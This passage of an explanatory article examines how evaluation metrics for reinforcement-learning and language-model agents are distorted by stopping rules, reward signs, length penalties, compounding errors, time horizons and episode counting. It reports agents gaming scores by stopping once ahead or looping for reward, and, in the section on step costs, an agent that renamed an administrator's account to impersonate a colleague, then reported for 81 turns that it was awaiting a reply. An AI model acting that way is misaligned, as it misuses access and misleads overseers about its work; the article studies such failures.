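| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 1/3 | 0.042 |
| 5 | 1/16 | 1/5 | 0.013 |
| 7 | 5/128 | 1/7 | 0.006 |

The full sum has a surprising value. Propp (2026), in *Estimating π with a Coin*, shows that if someone tosses a fair coin until heads first outnumber tails, the expected proportion of heads is $\pi/4$. A proportion $h$ of heads corresponds to an average reward of $2h - 1$, so the agent's expected average is

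$$2 \times \frac{\pi}{4} - 1 = \frac{\pi}{2} - 1 \approx 0.571.$$

Most of this comes from the half of tests in which the first action succeeds. The agent then has a perfect average and takes no further action that could lower it. In the other half, it keeps going until the early losses have almost no weight. A fast agent rarely has to wait long, because the chance of being ahead at some point is about 92 percent within the first 100 actions and over 97 percent within 1,000.

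The gain depends on giving every test equal weight. If the agent took many such tests and an examiner divided its total reward by its total number of actions, the result would approach zero, because the tests joined end to end are one long series of fair tosses. Total reward divided by total steps differs in the same way from the mean of the reward rates for each episode.

Hernández-Orallo gives the expected reward as 0.58, calculated as $0.79 \times 2 - 1$, for an agent that stops when its average exceeds zero. The 0.79 comes from a different stopping rule. His source, Ferguson's *Optimal Stopping and Applications*, attributes it to a rule by Chow and Robbins for maximizing the expected proportion of heads. Ferguson also describes the problem in terms of an experimenter who knows the true success rate and wants to "bias his estimate as much as possible". In *Rigorous computer analysis of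 the Chow-Robbins game*, Häggström and Wästlund (2012) put the value of the best possible rule between 0.792953 and 0.792956, or about 0.586 for rewards of +1 and −1.

The best rule sometimes continues after the first lead. With one head and no tails, the player should stop, since no proportion can beat 100 percent. With two heads and one tail, the player should go on, because the proportion is only 2/3 and a player who falls behind can wait for the tosses to even out again. The player should stop at 5–3 but continue at 6–4. But always waiting for a bigger lead would be a mistake. According to Propp, waiting for a lead of two gives an expected proportion of $\ln 2$, and therefore an average reward of only 0.386.

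So the correct figure for "stop once ahead" is 0.571, and the most any stopping rule can achieve is 0.586. The difference is too small to affect Hernández-Orallo's argument, because an agent with no skill can still expect more than half the maximum score in a test designed to give it zero.

### An average that shrinks while the agent waits

Hernández-Orallo's repair is to count fewer of the agent's actions the longer it has been idle. Suppose the test has lasted for a time $\tau$ (a duration again, as in SMART), and the agent has taken $n$ actions, the last of them at time $t_n$. The repaired score is the average of the first $n^*$ rewards, where

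$$n^* = \left\lfloor n \times \frac{t_n}{\tau} \right\rfloor$$

and the brackets mean rounding down. An agent that acts 100 times in ten minutes and then stops has 100 rewards in its average at that moment, 50 after twenty minutes and 25 after forty. The latest rewards drop out first.

For example, suppose an agent acts once a second and receives −1, −1, +1, −1, +1, +1, +1. Its total first becomes positive after seven seconds, when its average is 1/7, and it stops. After 14 seconds, only the first three rewards count and its score is −1/3. After 25 seconds, only the first reward counts and its score is −1. After 50 seconds, no rewards count and its score is zero.

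This outcome follows from the stopping rule. An agent that stops the first time it is ahead had a total of zero or less at every earlier point. Once it waits at all, the repaired average leaves out at least one action, so the score can't be positive.

More generally, the theorems show that in any balanced environment, an agent that eventually stops and doesn't know when the test will end cannot keep its score above zero as the test length grows without limit. The score of an agent that acts at random at a constant rate approaches zero, with or without a stopping rule. With the plain average, however, Hernández-Orallo also proves that a random agent can use a stopping rule to keep its expected score above zero in some balanced environment, for every test beyond a certain length.

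The guarantees apply in the limit of long tests and cover agents that stop for good, but an agent can still choose when to pause. Hernández-Orallo shows in a lemma that it should wait as long as its present score is higher than the score it can expect after its next action. The repaired average penalizes waiting but doesn't rule it out, and he concludes that such timing can't be eliminated and has to count as part of the agent's behaviour. His last theorem shows that no single way of timing actions is best in every balanced environment. The repaired average has eleven of the twelve properties he wants from a score, lacking only robustness to timing.

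The repair can also put honest agents at a disadvantage. If each decision takes more than twice as long as all the work before it, then just before each new action, fewer than half of the agent's actions so far count. A cruder method that answers quickly could then score higher. The repair also treats an agent that stops because it has finished the job the same as one that stops because it is ahead. The repaired average therefore suits a test with an endless supply of exercises much better than a fixed list of tasks. The assumption that the agent doesn't know the length of the test also matters, because many real tests have a published time limit.

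### Rewards that favour stalling or quitting

An agent that maximizes return per episode instead of an average can still gain by changing the length of the episode. Whether it should lengthen or shorten the episode depends on the sign of the reward for an ordinary step.

Suppose a goal is 15 steps away and reaching it gives a reward of 10. If every step also gives +1, an agent that goes straight to the goal scores 25, while one that wanders until a time limit of 100 steps scores 100. If every step gives −1 instead, going straight to the goal scores −5, while an agent that can end the episode on its first step scores −1 by doing so. A positive reward per step favours stalling and a negative one favours quitting, unless the reward for the goal is large enough to outweigh it.

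This is harder to see when another program produces the reward than when a programmer writes it by hand. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a classifier called the discriminator learns to tell an expert's actions from the agent's, and the agent earns reward for actions that look like the expert's. Let $D$ be the discriminator's estimate, between 0 and 1, that an action came from the expert. One common reward, $-\log(1-D)$, is never negative, and another, $\log D$, is never positive. The agent gets zero after the episode ends, so the first formula already gives it a reason to prolong the episode, and the second a reason to cut it short.

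Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, work through a small example with the positive formula. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. The agent can go from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again, and then to the goal. The backward move earns about zero because the expert never makes it, but the agent twice collects the reward for moving from 1 to 2. With their values of 0.3 for that move and 0.477 for the final one, and a discount factor of 0.99, the agent gets a return of about 1.06 by looping, compared with about 0.77 by copying the expert's route.

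They also tested how well an agent could do with only the sign of the reward. They fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5 for every action, which made the reward a positive constant with no information about the expert or the task. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the agent still reached an episode reward of around 1,000, about a third of the expert's, and did better than an agent trained to copy the expert's actions directly. In the standard version, Hopper's own reward includes a bonus of 1 for each step survived, for up to 1,000 steps. The agent may therefore have learned only to stay upright, which would be enough to score about 1,000.

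The same formula failed on a task that rewards speed, in which a simulated robot arm had to reach a block in as few frames as possible. With the positive reward and no correction for episode endings, the agent completely failed to recover the expert's behaviour, even though it had 600 human demonstrations to learn from. Where the reward's sign suited the task, the formula had produced a third of expert performance with no demonstrations.

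### Information in the ending, and episodes of fixed length

The documentation for imitation, a library for learning from demonstrations and human feedback, warns about this problem. Someone has to design the condition that ends an episode, and that condition reveals much of what the designer wants. CartPole, a pole-balancing task, ends when the pole falls, and MountainCar ends when the car reaches the top. According to the documentation, an algorithm can solve either task by learning "a single bit: the sign of the reward". A constant positive reward leads the agent to keep the pole up, and a constant negative reward leads it to drive out of the valley as fast as it can. A high score on either task is therefore very weak evidence that an algorithm can learn what people want.

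The developers add that GAIL can reach a third of expert performance without any demonstrations, citing Kostrikov and colleagues' result on Hopper. That result comes from one robot, one reward formula and a discriminator that never learned anything, so it is better evidence about Hopper's episode endings than about GAIL in general. But it does support the developers' main worry that an algorithm can beat a rival simply because its built-in bias happens to match the task.

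Kostrikov and colleagues correct the bias by letting the algorithm learn a reward for the state after an episode has ended, instead of fixing it at zero. The discriminator can then score an ending according to whether the expert would have wanted it. On the robot arm, the corrected algorithm quickly learned to imitate the human demonstrations. But the developers of the imitation library argue that the ending still leaks information about the task, and that the correction only allows all algorithms to exploit it equally.

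Their own remedy is to make every episode the same length, whatever the agent does. A constant reward then adds up to the same return for every policy, so the agent gains nothing by stalling or quitting. By default, the library raises an error if a user tries to train GAIL or two other reward-learning algorithms on episodes of variable length. It has no such check for methods that learn from individual actions, since those methods get no information about how an episode ends.

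Fixed-length episodes can also remove the advantage of skipping, provided each episode contains only one task. If every task in the earlier example lasted nine steps, an agent that finished or skipped early would have to wait for the rest. In a pair of one easy and one hard task, an agent that skips the hard one would then earn 1 in 18 steps, or 0.06 per step, and an agent that solves both would earn 2 in 18, or 0.11. Reward per step would be proportional to the completion rate. If a fixed-length episode contains a queue of tasks, however, an agent that skips still reaches the next task sooner, and the one-in-eight rule still applies.

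Fixed-length episodes tend to slow training, because they include stretches in which the outcome is already settled and the agent's actions no longer matter. If a beginner drops the pole after 20 steps of a 500-step episode, the pole is just lying there for the remaining 480 steps, and the agent learns little from them. The developers therefore let users switch off the check in some cases, such as when the behaviour is complex and the ending reveals only something trivial about it. For example, a robot might have to solve a Rubik's cube in episodes that end if it falls over. Even then, the developers ask researchers to disclose prominently that the endings carry information.

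## How longer solutions are marked down

An agent that attempts every task and never stalls can still lose marks for taking a long route to a correct solution. Discounting, per-step penalties, time limits and path weighting all mark down longer solutions, but the same solution can score very differently under each. The choice of rule therefore affects how high a learning curve rises and where it appears to flatten.

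### The price of four extra steps

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) give a simple comparison in *Reward Machines*, a paper on finite-state machines that determine which rewards apply at each stage of a task. Completing the task pays 1 and every other step pays nothing. The best policy finishes in 100 steps, and another agent finishes in 104. Dividing the slower agent's score by the best possible score gives

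$$\text{reward per step: } \frac{1/104}{1/100} \approx 0.96, \qquad \text{discounted return: } \frac{\gamma^{104}}{\gamma^{100}} = \gamma^4.$$

The discounted mark is 0.66 if $\gamma$ is 0.9 and 0.41 if $\gamma$ is 0.8. Toro Icarte and colleagues used normalized discounted reward in their earlier work but switched to reward per step because it doesn't depend on the discount factor.

One of their own algorithms makes detours of this kind. It divides a task into stages and learns to finish each stage as fast as possible. In a simulated office, an agent that has to deliver coffee walks to the nearest coffee machine, even when another machine would make the whole trip shorter. The algorithm's curve rises quickly but settles below the optimum. A reader would probably call this a minor flaw at 0.96 and a serious failure at 0.41.

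The discounted mark depends only on the number of extra steps. With $\gamma = 0.9$, four extra steps reduce the mark from 1 to 0.66, whether the task takes 10 steps or 1,000. Under reward per step, the same four steps reduce the mark to 0.71 on the 10-step task and to 0.996 on the 1,000-step task. For short detours, the two rules roughly agree when $1/(1-\gamma)$ equals the length of the task. For a 100-step task, this means $\gamma = 0.99$, and four extra steps then reduce the mark to about 0.96 under both rules.

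Discounting can also reverse a ranking. Suppose one agent always takes 20 steps, while another takes 10 or 40 with equal probability, for a mean of 25. The steady agent earns more reward per step (0.05 versus 0.04), but with $\gamma = 0.9$ its mean discounted return is lower (0.12 versus 0.18). The erratic agent's fast episodes raise its mean return more than its slow ones lower it, because a reward that arrives after 20 steps has already lost most of its value.

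The table applies several rules to a solution of 104 steps and one of 200. Each mark is relative to the 100-step optimum.

| Rule | 104 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Reward per step | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| Discounting, $\gamma = 0.99$ | 0.96 | 0.37 |
| Discounting, $\gamma = 0.9$ | 0.66 | 0.00003 |
| Cost of 0.005 per step | 0.96 | 0 |
| Time limit of 150 steps | 1 | 0 |
| Path weighting | 0.96 | 0.50 |

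Solving a task in $T$ steps gives a return of $1 - cT$, where $c$ is the penalty per step. If $c$ is 0.005, the return is 0.50 for the 100-step solution and 0 for the 200-step solution.

A step penalty can also make quitting or skipping the better choice, as in the earlier examples. If the penalty is 0.05 per step, the 8 extra steps on a hard task subtract 0.4 from the return, so an agent that succeeds on fewer than 40 percent of its attempts does better by skipping.

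On a single task, a time limit gives full marks up to the limit and none beyond it. If the limit is 150 steps, an agent that cuts its solution from 300 steps to 160 shows no progress on its learning curve, which then jumps when the agent saves another ten steps. The score changes more gradually if the agent can repeat the task within the limit. Toro Icarte and colleagues gave a simulated cheetah-like robot 1,000 steps to run back and forth between two points, with a reward of 1,000 per lap. One algorithm reached about nine laps and another about six, or roughly 111 and 167 steps per lap. The slower one ran at full speed to each point and overshot it.

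### Weighting success by the length of the path

Researchers who train agents to navigate buildings often use a score called success weighted by path length, or SPL, which Anderson, Chang and colleagues introduced in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2018). For $N$ tasks,

$$\text{SPL} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i\,\frac{\ell_i}{\max(p_i,\, \ell_i)},$$

where $S_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, $\ell_i$ is the length of the shortest path to the goal, and $p_i$ is the length of the path the agent took. A success by the shortest path counts 1 and a success by a path twice as long counts 1/2. Every failure counts zero, however long it lasts.

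An agent that solves 70 percent of its tasks with paths twice as long as necessary scores $0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.35$. An agent that solves 40 percent with the shortest paths scores 0.40 and ranks higher, although it leaves 60 percent of the tasks unsolved and the first agent leaves only 30 percent. The first agent would rank higher if its paths were less than 1.75 times the shortest length, because $0.7/1.75 = 0.4$.

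If these were two checkpoints of the same agent, its SPL would fall from 0.40 to 0.35 as its completion rate rose from 40 to 70 percent. That would require the agent to get slower at tasks it could already solve. If it kept its direct paths on those and solved the additional 30 percent with paths twice as long as the shortest, SPL would rise to 0.55. A newly solved task can never lower SPL by itself, because SPL compares each path with the shortest one for the same task. This is an important advantage over reward per step, which went from 0.5 to 0.2 to 0.33 in the example with easy and hard tasks as the agent learned the hard tasks and then solved them faster. If five steps is the shortest solution to a hard task, SPL goes from 0.5 to 0.78 to 1 over the same stages.

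Calculating SPL requires knowing the shortest path, which a program can work out from the map of a simulated building, but nobody knows the shortest solution for most software tasks. A single SPL value is also ambiguous. An agent could score 0.35 by taking the shortest path on 35 percent of its tasks and failing the rest, or by solving more tasks with longer paths.

### When steps have a real price

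A penalty for length is justified when steps cost money, take time or add risk, and its size should match that burden. Suppose each solved task is worth $V$, the shortest path costs $C$, and failed attempts cost nothing. Over 100 tasks, the agent that solves 70 by double-length paths earns $70V - 140C$, and the agent that solves 40 by shortest paths earns $40V - 40C$. The second agent is better only if $C$ is more than 30 percent of $V$. SPL ranks the second agent higher, which is correct for a delivery robot that spends a third of its fee on the shortest trip but incorrect for one that spends a tenth.

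Discounting is exactly right for one kind of risk, in which each step has a probability $h$ of ending the work for good, for example because a robot breaks down. A reward that takes $T$ steps then arrives with probability $(1-h)^T$, so setting $\gamma = 1 - h$ makes the discounted return equal to the expected reward. A factor of 0.9 would suit a job in which each step has a 10% chance of ending the work, but few jobs are that risky.

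The number of steps is sometimes a poor measure of harm. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed the administrator's account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent its question to someone else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The run contained 98 actions but only two changes to the outside world, the renamed account and the misdirected message. A flat penalty per step would fall mostly on the waiting and hardly at all on the renaming. Designers can also directly penalize what they want to limit. The cheetah-like robot, for instance, received a penalty on every step that grew with the square of the force it applied to its joints.

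### How small errors add up

The formula for a fatal risk also applies when the danger is the agent's own mistakes. Suppose each step succeeds independently with probability $s$, and a single error ruins the task. A task of $n$ steps then succeeds with probability $s^n$. The length at which success falls to one half follows from

$$s^n = \tfrac{1}{2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln(1/2)}{\ln s} \approx \frac{0.69}{1-s}.$$

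The approximation holds when $s$ is close to 1, and it shows that halving the error rate doubles this length.

| Success per step ($s$) | 1-step task | 10-step task | 100-step task | Length at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 98% | 82% | 13% | 34 |
| 0.99 | 99% | 90% | 37% | 69 |
| 0.995 | 99.5% | 95% | 61% | 138 |
| 0.999 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 693 |

When an agent's success rate per step rises from 0.98 to 0.995, its error rate falls by three quarters. This raises its learning curve by 1.5 points on one-step tasks, which looks like a plateau, but raises completion from 13 to 61 percent on 100-step tasks, which looks like a breakthrough. Neither shape comes from a change in the pace of learning.

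*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) bases its argument on this formula. For the 50 percent length to double repeatedly from 1 step to 64, success per step has to rise from 0.50 to 0.71, 0.84, 0.92, 0.96, 0.98 and 0.99. These gains shrink with each doubling, so a test of single steps would show progress slowing while the length of manageable tasks grew exponentially.

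The formula assumes a constant error rate and no way to recover from an error. Sinha and colleagues adopt these assumptions only to illustrate the effect, and their own experiments contradict the constant error rate.

### Testing whether the error rate is constant

They gave language models a dictionary that assigned whole numbers from −99 to 99 to common five-letter words. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers supplied the plan and the knowledge, so the task measured only how reliably the models carried out the plan.

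They tested open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and had them answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best one, Qwen3-32B, had the correct total in fewer than half its runs. If the error rate were constant, its accuracy per turn would be at most about 95.5 percent, which is hard to reconcile with a nearly perfect start. Direct measurements confirmed that accuracy per turn fell during the runs.

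To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of the model's earlier answers. The more wrong answers they inserted, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, an effect they call self-conditioning. Smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start even when the record was fully correct, which suggests that long inputs are a separate problem. Models with more than 200 billion parameters mostly did not have the long-input problem, but they still self-conditioned. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not self-condition, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong.

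In another test, the researchers asked models from 2025 to add many numbers in a single turn and looked for the largest count each could add correctly at least 80 percent of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 numbers, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. A short test can miss much of this difference. If error rates were constant and errors independent, GPT-5 would make about one error in 9,800 additions and Gemini 2.5 Pro about one in 540, so on ten additions they would score 99.9 and 98 percent.

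The running total is an artificial task with no choice of actions and only one correct path. Sinha and colleagues say success on it is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tested whether success follows $s^n$, using nine models, most of them small or old by current standards, and four kinds of artificial task with up to 32 steps. Mittal fitted three curves to the results for each combination of model and task, and the geometric curve $s^n$ fitted best in 28 of 36 cases. In the other eight, success stayed high up to some length and then collapsed.

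A good geometric fit doesn't establish a constant error rate, however, since it was compared only with a straight line and a threshold. In Mittal's long runs, accuracy per step fell from an average of 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last, which is evidence against a constant rate. Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V3 also did worse than a constant rate would predict on the most realistic task, in which an agent followed a hidden chain by inspecting one link at a time. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 87 percent of trials with 8 links, so a constant error rate would predict $0.87^2$, or 76 percent, with 16 links, but it succeeded in only 13 percent. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 67 to 27 percent, against a prediction of 45. Every success rate on this task is a multiple of one fifteenth, which suggests about 15 trials per rate, so no single comparison is strong evidence. One small model did better with 16 links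 than with 4.

The two studies seem to disagree about whether a shorter history helps. Mittal found that success fell faster with length when the agent saw only a shortened record of its work, while Sinha and colleagues found that removing earlier turns reduced self-conditioning. The results may differ because deletion helps when the record is full of errors but hurts when it contains results the agent still needs.

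Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, lengthened more realistic tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They either inserted necessary steps, such as permission checks, or joined several tasks into one. Across more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude 4 models, success held up or fell gradually at first and then dropped sharply. A constant error rate fits these curves poorly, because under $s^n$ each added step removes the same fraction of the remaining success rate, so the largest losses come at the start. However, the curves' horizontal axis counts subtasks, which can each contain any number of steps. The drop came very early on websites and later for operating systems and databases, so a safe length in one domain is a poor guide to the safe length in another.

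### Steps required and steps taken

In all these calculations, $n$ is the number of steps the task requires, which Wang, Bai and colleagues define as the minimum number of effective actions under an optimal policy. Finding and buying a pair of headphones online takes eight, for example. A simple task still counts as short even if an agent spends 50 actions on it because it keeps failing at one part.

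The number of steps an agent takes depends on its errors and how it responds to them. Wang, Wen and colleagues note that repeated failures can turn a twenty-operation task into eighty. Suppose each step succeeds with probability $s$, and the agent notices every failed step and retries it until it succeeds. It then always completes an $n$-step task, in $n/s$ steps on average. With $s = 1/4$, a 20-step task takes an average of 80 steps. Without retries, the same agent would complete the task less than once in a trillion attempts.

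The rules that mark down length would heavily penalize this persistent agent. Its reward per step is a quarter of the optimum, and a limit of 60 steps would turn most of its successes into failures. The penalty might be fair if steps use a lot of resources, but the agent's ability to recover is also a skill, which $s^n$ leaves out.

Evidence on how well agents recover is limited. Wang, Wen and colleagues used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The error that led to the failure typically occurred about a fifth of the way through. In 72 percent of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure, but the agents rarely acted on it, and no response removed the error. Because the sample contains only failures, it can't show how often agents catch a mistake and go on to succeed.

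Plotting success against the number of steps taken is misleading for the same reason. Errors lengthen runs, so failures may be more common among the longest runs even if every task requires the same number of steps.

### Measuring length in human time

For many tasks, nobody can count the required steps, but people can time themselves doing the work. The nonprofit METR uses these times to measure the abilities of AI models. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, a model's 50 percent time horizon is how long people take to do tasks on which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. The horizon describes how difficult a task is, not how long the agent takes. The agent is usually several times faster than a person, partly because it takes fewer actions.

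METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It takes the geometric mean of their successful times, runs each model six times per task, and fits a logistic curve. With human time $t$ on a logarithmic scale, the curve has the form

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $h$ is the 50 percent horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls. At $t = h$ the probability is one half.

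The formula doesn't include the agent's own steps, so a correct but roundabout solution gets full credit if it stays within the limits on time and tokens (the units of text a model processes). METR checks whether models had enough tokens, because a tight limit would make a slow agent look like an incapable one.

GPT-5's 50% time horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but it didn't have an even chance of success on every task near that length. Of the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of the uncertainty about whether it will succeed therefore comes from which task it gets, rather than from random mistakes during the task.

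METR also excludes tasks that are long only because they repeat a shorter task. It counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could share the work. By that standard, adding 2,176 numbers is not a long task, so the lengths Sinha and colleagues report are not comparable with time horizons.

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), put the horizon of the OpenAI model o3 at around 110 minutes and the doubling time since 2019 at about seven months. By early 2026, models were becoming too capable for the tasks to measure well. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The test had few very long tasks, and the human completion times for many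 of those were estimated rather than measured. In May, METR warned that it considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with that set of tasks.

On November 20, 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update that adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. Models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

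Measuring task difficulty by human completion time can distort apparent progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Extending a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model's horizon could jump across this flat range after a modest gain in ability, much as a small gain per step can look like a large one on a 100-step task.

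The human times are uncertain too. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) traced this uncertainty through METR's calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for people's failed attempts, which METR's average leaves out, raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. One untested possibility is that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger experts, whose times would make those tasks look shorter than they are and could also change the doubling time.

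## Which episodes get counted, and against what

Two agents can solve the same tasks in the same number of steps and still have different learning curves, because a curve's shape also depends on the unit on its horizontal axis and on which episodes each average includes.

### Steps, episodes and decisions

Patterson and colleagues imagine two agents in an episodic task. One explores for 9,999 steps in its first episode and builds a model of its surroundings. The other has no model and finds the goal in 100 steps. In its second episode, the explorer may already be close to the best policy, so on a plot against episodes it seems to have learned the task in a single attempt. But it has had about a hundred times as much experience as the model-free agent had after one episode. A plot against steps would include the 9,899 further steps of practice that the model-free agent gets before the explorer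 begins its second episode, and may show little difference between the two.

An episode budget, which trains every agent for the same number of episodes, makes an agent that explores for a long time at the start look better than it should. Patterson and colleagues use a budget of steps because they care about how well an agent does with each sample of experience. They also do so because a poor agent can take extremely long to finish a fixed number of episodes, which makes running times hard to predict.

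In many Atari games, an episode budget favours agents that find a good policy early. Good players survive longer, so these agents get more practice per episode, and their lead may grow for that reason alone. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* recommends a budget of video frames instead. When the budget runs out, the agent finishes the game in progress, so the last score is complete.

Even within one game, some programs end an episode when the player loses a life, and others only when the game is over. In *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, Castro (2025) reports that the libraries CleanRL and Stable-Baselines3 follow the first rule by default, while Dopamine and Gymnasium follow the second. He also shows that the choice can greatly affect an agent's performance. It can change the logged returns even if the agent plays identically. A player who has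 five lives and scores 100 points on each has a return of 100 per episode under the first rule and 500 under the second, unless the program counts whole games separately. The test function in Stable-Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.common.evaluation* counts whole games if the user has added the library's monitoring tool to the environment.

Step counts are also ambiguous when an agent holds one action for several steps. *Utilizing Skipped Frames in Action Repeats via Pseudo-Actions* (2021) distinguishes environment steps, which count every update of the environment, from agent steps, which count only the agent's decisions. Atari agents usually hold each action for four frames, so the standard training length of 200 million frames is 50 million decisions. But *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) applies one four-frame skip on top of another, so each decision lasts 16 frames,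 and a million decisions cover 16 million frames instead of 4 million.

Suppose two agents both reach a success rate of 90 percent after a million environment steps, but one chooses a new action at every step and the other at every fourth step. Their learning curves reach 90 percent at the same point when plotted against environment steps, but the second agent seems to learn four times as fast when the curves are plotted against decisions.

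An agent can also learn how long to hold each action. *TempoRL* (Biedenkapp, Rajan and colleagues, 2021) reports steps and decisions separately for agents of this kind. On Mountain-Car, the TempoRL agent needed only about 50 decisions per episode, a third as many as a standard agent, and it also learned faster over the same number of training steps. Pendulum was harder for it, because an agent that holds an action too long overshoots the balancing point. The standard agent scored 0.92 for area under the learning curve, where higher is better, and the TempoRL agent scored between 0.88 and 0.90, so it learned slightly more slowly. But the TempoRL agent eventually needed only about half as many decisions, so it would probably have appeared to learn faster if the curves had been plotted against decisions instead of steps.

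Holding actions can also bring a real gain. *An Analysis of Frame-skipping in Reinforcement Learning* (Kalyanakrishnan, Aravindan and colleagues, 2021) notes that on many Atari games, algorithms find substantially better policies when they hold each action, in some cases for as many as 180 frames. The agent loses some reward because it reacts less often, but the task takes fewer decisions and is therefore easier to learn. This kind of gain also appears when performance is plotted against environment steps, which makes them the safer axis for comparing agents that act at different rates. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* recommends including skipped frames in any count of training data.

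Decisions are the better unit when each one takes a lot of computation, for example because a large model has to process an image before every action. *V-ICAL Bench* (2026), which tests AI models in interactive environments such as games, limits the number of decisions per episode and repeats each chosen action over several frames.

Counting updates doesn't avoid the problem. *For How Long Should We Be Punching?* (2026) includes fighting-game agents that choose how long to hold each action, with the widest range being 4 to 32 frames. Each update uses 512 steps from each copy of the game. If those steps are decisions, one update could cover anywhere from 2,048 to 16,384 frames per copy.

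### Moving windows

A program that averages over its most recent episodes usually uses a fixed number of them, so the amount of experience in the average depends on how long the episodes are.

According to *Constant episode_reward_mean over training, even setting horizon parameter*, each point on RLlib's curve is the mean of the last 100 completed episodes, so the curve can stay flat while no episode finishes. The user who asked about the flat stretches fixed them by changing how much experience each iteration collected. A plot of the number of completed episodes would have shown the cause. RLlib's metrics_num_episodes_for_smoothing setting changes how many episodes are averaged.

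Averaging over a window of recent episodes can also make a sudden change look gradual. Suppose an agent earns 1 for every step it keeps a pole balanced, and each iteration collects 4,000 steps. The agent suddenly improves from 20 steps per episode to 500. After that, only eight episodes finish per iteration, so new episodes take 12 or 13 iterations to fill a window of 100. The curve climbs steadily during those iterations, although the agent has stopped improving. If the agent later falls back to 20 steps, 200 episodes finish in the next iteration and the whole loss appears at once. In a maze, better agents finish sooner, so gains appear quickly and losses slowly.

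The delay matters less in longer training runs. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* reports the average score of the last 100 episodes before an agent reaches 10, 50, 100 and 200 million frames. Even if each episode lasted 10,000 frames, 100 episodes would make up only half a percent of the 200 million frames.

### Short episodes finish first

Researchers often speed up testing by running many copies of an environment at once. If the program keeps the first results to arrive, the sample favours short episodes. *Evaluation*, a guide to testing agents trained with a curriculum (a planned sequence of tasks), describes this as an easy mistake to make and gives the example of saving the first 10 results.

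The effect can be extreme. Suppose ten environments start together and each new episode is equally likely to be short or long. A short episode lasts 10 steps and has a return of 0, while a long one lasts 100 steps and has a return of 1. The true mean return is 0.5.

No long episode can finish before step 100. Until then, each environment produces one zero after another until it happens to start a long episode. The first five results are therefore all zeros unless long episodes occupy all ten environments before five short ones have finished. For that to happen, at least ten of the first 14 episodes must be long, which has probability

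$$\sum_{k=10}^{14} \binom{14}{k} \frac{1}{2^{14}} \approx 0.09.$$

So the test gives a mean of exactly zero about nine times in ten. Over many such tests, the mean averages about 0.03.

If the short episodes were the successes, the same test would report a perfect score nine times in ten for an agent that fails half the time. It would similarly overrate an agent that either solves a maze in 10 steps or wanders until a time limit of 100.

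Collecting more results reduces the bias. When the program stops after 100 results, only nine unfinished episodes are missing from the count, and the expected mean is at most 0.045 too low. With a single environment there is no bias, because each episode must finish before the next one starts.

Stable-Baselines3's *Evaluation Helper* solves the problem by dividing the episodes among the environments in advance. For $n$ episodes and $m$ environments numbered from 0 to $m-1$, environment $i$ has a quota of

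$$\left\lfloor \frac{n+i}{m} \right\rfloor$$

episodes, where the brackets again mean rounding down. With five episodes and ten environments, the last five environments have a quota of one each and the others have none. The program waits until every quota is full and ignores any extra episodes. Whether an episode counts no longer depends on how quickly it ends, so the expected mean is 0.5. The price is time. In this example the test nearly always takes 100 steps, because the chance that all five counted episodes are short is only about 3 percent.

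Early training curves can have the same bias. If the first iteration collects 50 steps from each of the ten environments, every finished episode in its log is short and earned no reward. The curve then rises when the first long episodes finish, even if the agent hasn't changed.

### When the mix of tasks changes

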